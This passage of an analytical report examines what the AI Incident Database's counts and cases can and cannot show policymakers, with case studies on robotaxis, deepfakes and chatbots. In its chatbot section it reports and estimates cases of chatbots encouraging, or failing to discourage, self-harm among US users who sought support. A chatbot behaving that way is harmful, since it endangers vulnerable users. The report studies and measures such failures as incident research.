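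In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2023) compared the information recorded by the AIID and two similar catalogues. The AIID had detailed fields, including ones for the system's techniques and level of autonomy. It also had fields for the beginning and end of an incident, where the others had only a year. But the catalogues relied heavily on news coverage, and detailed fields are of limited use when the journalist didn't have the information. Sidhu and colleagues cite the study to support the point that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk.

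Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University returned to the subject at the NIST workshop in May 2026. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposed a mandatory, federally overseen database of first-hand reports that officials could validate and investigate. Engineers and whistleblowers could report anonymously. Turri also suggested linking incidents to registers of AI systems so that investigators could trace how a system changed over its lifetime.

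The AIID has improved in some of these respects since 2023. Version 2 warns researchers that a product may change substantially while keeping its name, and it encourages editors to use court filings and regulators' notices where they can. Software also now does some of the classification. The Dutch record includes labels that an automated classifier assigned from MIT's taxonomy of AI risks, and according to the page, no person has corrected them. Even so, Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no taxonomy covered the full database.

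Turri's proposals would make more facts available, but they would not settle where one incident ends and another begins. Sidhu and colleagues list that as an open problem, along with how to count repeated failures and harm spread across many people. They also found that the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents includes an end date but does not formally define it. The end could be the day a company fixed its system or the day the harm stopped, and in a case like the Dutch scandal those dates might be years apart.

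## What can policymakers infer from the database's counts and cases?

The AIID can show that a particular kind of harm has happened, and its reports often explain how. The number of incidents is harder to interpret because it depends on how dangerous AI systems are, how widely people use them, and what journalists and submitters notice. McGregor has co-written two papers that try to separate these influences, and both give policymakers good reasons not to rely on the raw count.

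### Which harms reach the database

In the 2026 editorial guide, Atherton and McGregor ask researchers to treat the AIID as a selective record "rather than a complete census of AI harm". They expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It probably under-represents harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms that occur as part of ordinary administration. A country or sector with no records may still have had incidents.

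*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the selection as a series of filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part and keep a record of it. That record then has to reach someone who reports it, the report has to enter the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition. A fatal robotaxi crash passes all these filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may not, because no victim can afford a lawsuit and no journalist covers the story.

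*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a University of Cambridge study conducted independently of the maintainers, reached similar conclusions. It analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and found that the incidents were neither a full nor a representative set of AI harms and that the reports came almost exclusively from English-language media. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. The researchers suspected that this reflected the interests of the small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports.

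They also cast doubt on McGregor's 2021 suggestion that the number of reports on an incident roughly measures public interest. One prolific submitter told them that the search for more reports ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting or time ran out.

Counts by company need the same caution. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count may reflect a company's broad range of products or the way editors applied tags. Merging two duplicate company records can also change a total without any new incident.

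The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) depends less on volunteers. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a commercial news service. When *A pragmatic classification framework* compared the two databases, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents. These counts exaggerate how much more complete AIM is, because it processes articles in a four-day window, so later coverage of an old event can appear as a new incident, and it also includes general stories about a trend. A search for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm produced 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

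### Why a rising count does not show rising danger

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) highlights that the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that part of the increase comes from journalists examining AI more closely. The higher count alone therefore does not show that AI became more dangerous.

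The count combines three quantities:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded*

Exposure is the opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. In the invented example below, exposure triples, harm per use halves, and the share of harms that gets recorded doubles.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 1 million | 3 million |
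| Harms per 10,000 uses | 2 | 1 |
| Total harms | 200 | 300 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 |

The count triples even though each use is half as risky. Total harm still rises by half, which matters to anyone who has to help the victims. The count would also triple if use and reporting stayed the same and the system became three times as dangerous, and policymakers can't tell the two cases apart from the count alone.

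Annual totals also change after publication. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the AIID's figures, notes that updates continue even for past years.

One possible correction is to divide by the amount of AI news. The OECD (2025) observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share partly adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it does not measure exposure. It would also fall if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' finances.

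### The comparison with California's collision reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where the AIID can be checked against better data. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares California's data with 75 AIID incidents, supported by 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. The state's data are independent of the AIID's maintainers, but the analysis is not, because McGregor co-wrote the paper.

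In the period both sources covered, the AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Late reporting did not explain the mismatch. Shifting the figures by two months raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months produced a statistically significant correlation.

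The researchers then borrowed an idea from public health, where officials with incomplete data classify the stage of an outbreak without knowing the exact number of cases. They defined six phases for AI harms:

1. No evidence that the harm has occurred.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion without effective controls.
4. A persistently high level without effective controls, called "endemic and unmitigated".
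5. A persistent but lower level with controls, called "endemic and mitigated".
6. Rare occurrence with effective controls.

They applied the same rules to each source, month by month. The rules assigned both sources the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement between the two datasets could not have exceeded 46%, because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months and the rules assigned those months to the first phase, which never applied to the California data. The 75 incidents also seem to include Teslas with supervising drivers, which the researchers removed only for a later part of the analysis. The researchers also give the overlap, January 2019 to February 2025, as 85 months, but those dates span 74. The exact agreement figure is therefore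 uncertain, but a monthly AIID count is clearly a poor substitute for mandatory reports.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the monthly count of incidents was almost flat, while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues took this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than growing risk, explained the number of incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it could easily be chance.

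### Expert panels and the deepfake case

Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models are inadequate on their own. A model of monthly counts cannot show whether incidents stopped because the cars became safer or because a company took them off the road. They therefore recommend that panels of experts determine the phase, using the models alongside their own knowledge of the industry.

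For example, the paper uses the AIID's reports to infer where companies were operating. Waymo's first recorded incident in California was in February 2016. A June 2022 collision showed that Cruise had begun operating there, and Cruise withdrew after an incident in October 2023. The paper says this approach identified two of the most important shifts in the state's data.

The idea is sensible, but Abraham and colleagues did the reasoning themselves rather than test an expert panel, and the same paper analysed the California data. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. A safety regulator would need to check that assumption. The researchers acknowledge that their reasoning found changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

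Deepfakes are harder still because nobody records how many are made. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used GitHub stars for eight deepfake tools as a stand-in for exposure, and Google search data to adjust for public attention. GitHub is a code-sharing site, and stars are bookmarks that users give to projects there.

Their model found a lasting increase from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The finding held when they changed the model's settings, but that does not show that stars measure use well. A person can star a tool and never run it, or make thousands of deepfakes with a commercial app that has no stars. Abraham and colleagues say the deepfake results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure.

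The choice of phase also depended on judgement. The six-phase rules classified the period since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic and unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level. They may be right, but the two labels suggest opposite conclusions about whether controls are working, so a panel would have to explain such a choice carefully.

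### Chatbots and self-harm

*A pragmatic classification framework* takes a simpler approach, comparing one year with the next. Its main example concerns US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers asked how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in these conversations. Matching AIID incidents rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025.

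The researchers estimated the real totals from other sources:

1. They used ChatGPT's user numbers and market share to estimate weekly US chatbot users. The figure grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They applied OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
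3. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.
4. They combined these figures to estimate 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm per exposure therefore fell from 0.60 (2.4 ÷ 4) to about 0.33 (4 ÷ 12), while total harm grew by two-thirds. This counts as "Mitigating" in the framework, because exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. A policymaker who saw only the label might not realise that the estimated number of harmful conversations had risen by 1.6 million.

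The researchers also ran a simulation that allowed for errors of up to roughly a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. It assigned 58.6% of the weight to "Mitigating", 31.6% to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "Escalating". The researchers set the error ranges by rough judgement, so 58.6% is not a measured probability that chatbots became safer.

The estimates also assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They came to depend more on this assumption as ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60%, and it may be wrong for the companion apps popular with teenagers. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so the share of bad responses in ordinary ones may be lower.

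A more basic limitation is that the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's rates of undesirable responses, so dividing harm by exposure largely gave them those rates back. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is essentially OpenAI's account of its own improvement, averaged over the year. That account may be accurate, but the AIID provides almost no independent evidence for it.

### Incident records as a lower bound

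Policymakers can use the AIID's count more narrowly, as a minimum number of harms. This requires no estimate of exposure or of the share of harms recorded, but each record must describe a separate, real event that fits the question.

The chatbot matches show how easily that condition can fail. Of the 12 for 2025, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories about a pattern affecting many people. The language model that assessed the records estimated that the 12 together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two of the composite stories.

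A safety test can show that a chatbot is capable of giving a dangerous answer, but it does not involve a user seeking support, and the current editorial guide does not normally count a failure that stays inside testing as an incident. A composite story may contain a good estimate, but it does not document individual events. A cautious lower bound for 2025 is therefore six cases, and even that assumes the allegations in them are true.

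A lower bound of six is very little help in judging scale when the estimate is 4 million. *A pragmatic classification framework* acknowledges that the lower bound usually has a limited effect at current levels of reporting. The lower bound is most useful for showing that a harm is real. Six well-documented cases could justify an investigation or a requirement for companies to disclose more. But they could not show that the problem is growing, because the lower bound also rises when more families sue or more journalists investigate.

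### Cases as evidence of how institutions respond

Richards and colleagues argue that the database is more valuable for studying what happens after a harm than for teaching engineers how to prevent it. News reports often lack technical detail, but they record what victims, companies and officials did next.

In Incident 597, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The attached reports describe the school's response, how parents organised and demanded a stronger one, why a police investigation struggled without copies of the images, and calls for new legislation. A legislator could learn from this case where existing procedures failed, even without knowing how many schools have had the same problem.

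Of the 48 incidents that editors had tagged with a response, 29% had no known developer or deployer, about three times the proportion in the whole database. Most incidents with no known developer or deployer involve deepfakes. The researchers suggest that when victims have nobody to hold responsible, they and others push harder for public action. The sample is small, so this is a hypothesis to investigate further.

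The database's response tags are unreliable. Under the database's definition, a response was an official statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for an incident, but 97% of the reports tagged as responses did not meet that definition. Many described the reactions of victims or legislators. Anyone using the tags to measure corporate accountability would need to read the reports first.

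### How a blog post became a "study"

On February 2, 2026, Atherton published a roundup of 108 incidents newly added to the AIID. One heading read "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

The roundup showed scammers repeatedly using faked endorsements from public figures, in Thailand, Sweden, Australia, Greece and elsewhere. One Swedish case reportedly involved 5,000 investors and losses of 500 million kronor. These cases support the claim that some deepfake fraud is organised and large. But Atherton did not estimate how much fraud uses deepfakes or how often people encounter it, and a batch of new records is not a representative sample. *A pragmatic classification framework* found the trend in deepfake scams unclassifiable.

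Abraham and colleagues treat the headline as a warning. They write that giving "an informal blog post" the status of a study shows how much the public wants such declarations and how much responsibility comes with making them. But in a June 2026 post, McGregor listed the Guardian's coverage among the database's achievements and called the AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world".

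McGregor co-wrote the paper that contains the warning, so the two accounts are difficult to reconcile. The coverage shows that the AIID can draw public attention to a real problem. But the phrase "standard measure" suggests something the database does not provide and conflicts with the editorial guide's caution about counts.

### MIT's tracker

MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause and severity to make the records more useful for policymaking, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language-model system run by Arcola AI does the classifying. An official interested in fraud can filter the incidents, see which ones the system rated as severe, and read the original reports.

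The tracker also displays trends. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Shares are somewhat safer to compare over time than totals, because a general increase in reporting affects every category. They can still mislead if journalists become especially interested in deepfakes. A category's share can also fall while its count rises, for example from 40 of 100 incidents to 60 of 300.

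MIT advises users to treat the patterns as indicative and to check them with further analysis. Voluntary reporting creates sampling bias, and some classifications will be wrong. MIT notes that the severity scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates one incident at a time.

The tracker uses the AIID's own records, so it cannot independently confirm the database's trends. Simon Mylius of Arcola AI and Peter Slattery of MIT also co-wrote both 2026 monitoring papers with McGregor. Of the studies of AIID data discussed in this section, only the Cambridge analysis came from researchers outside this group, and it did not compare the database with an outside count of harms.
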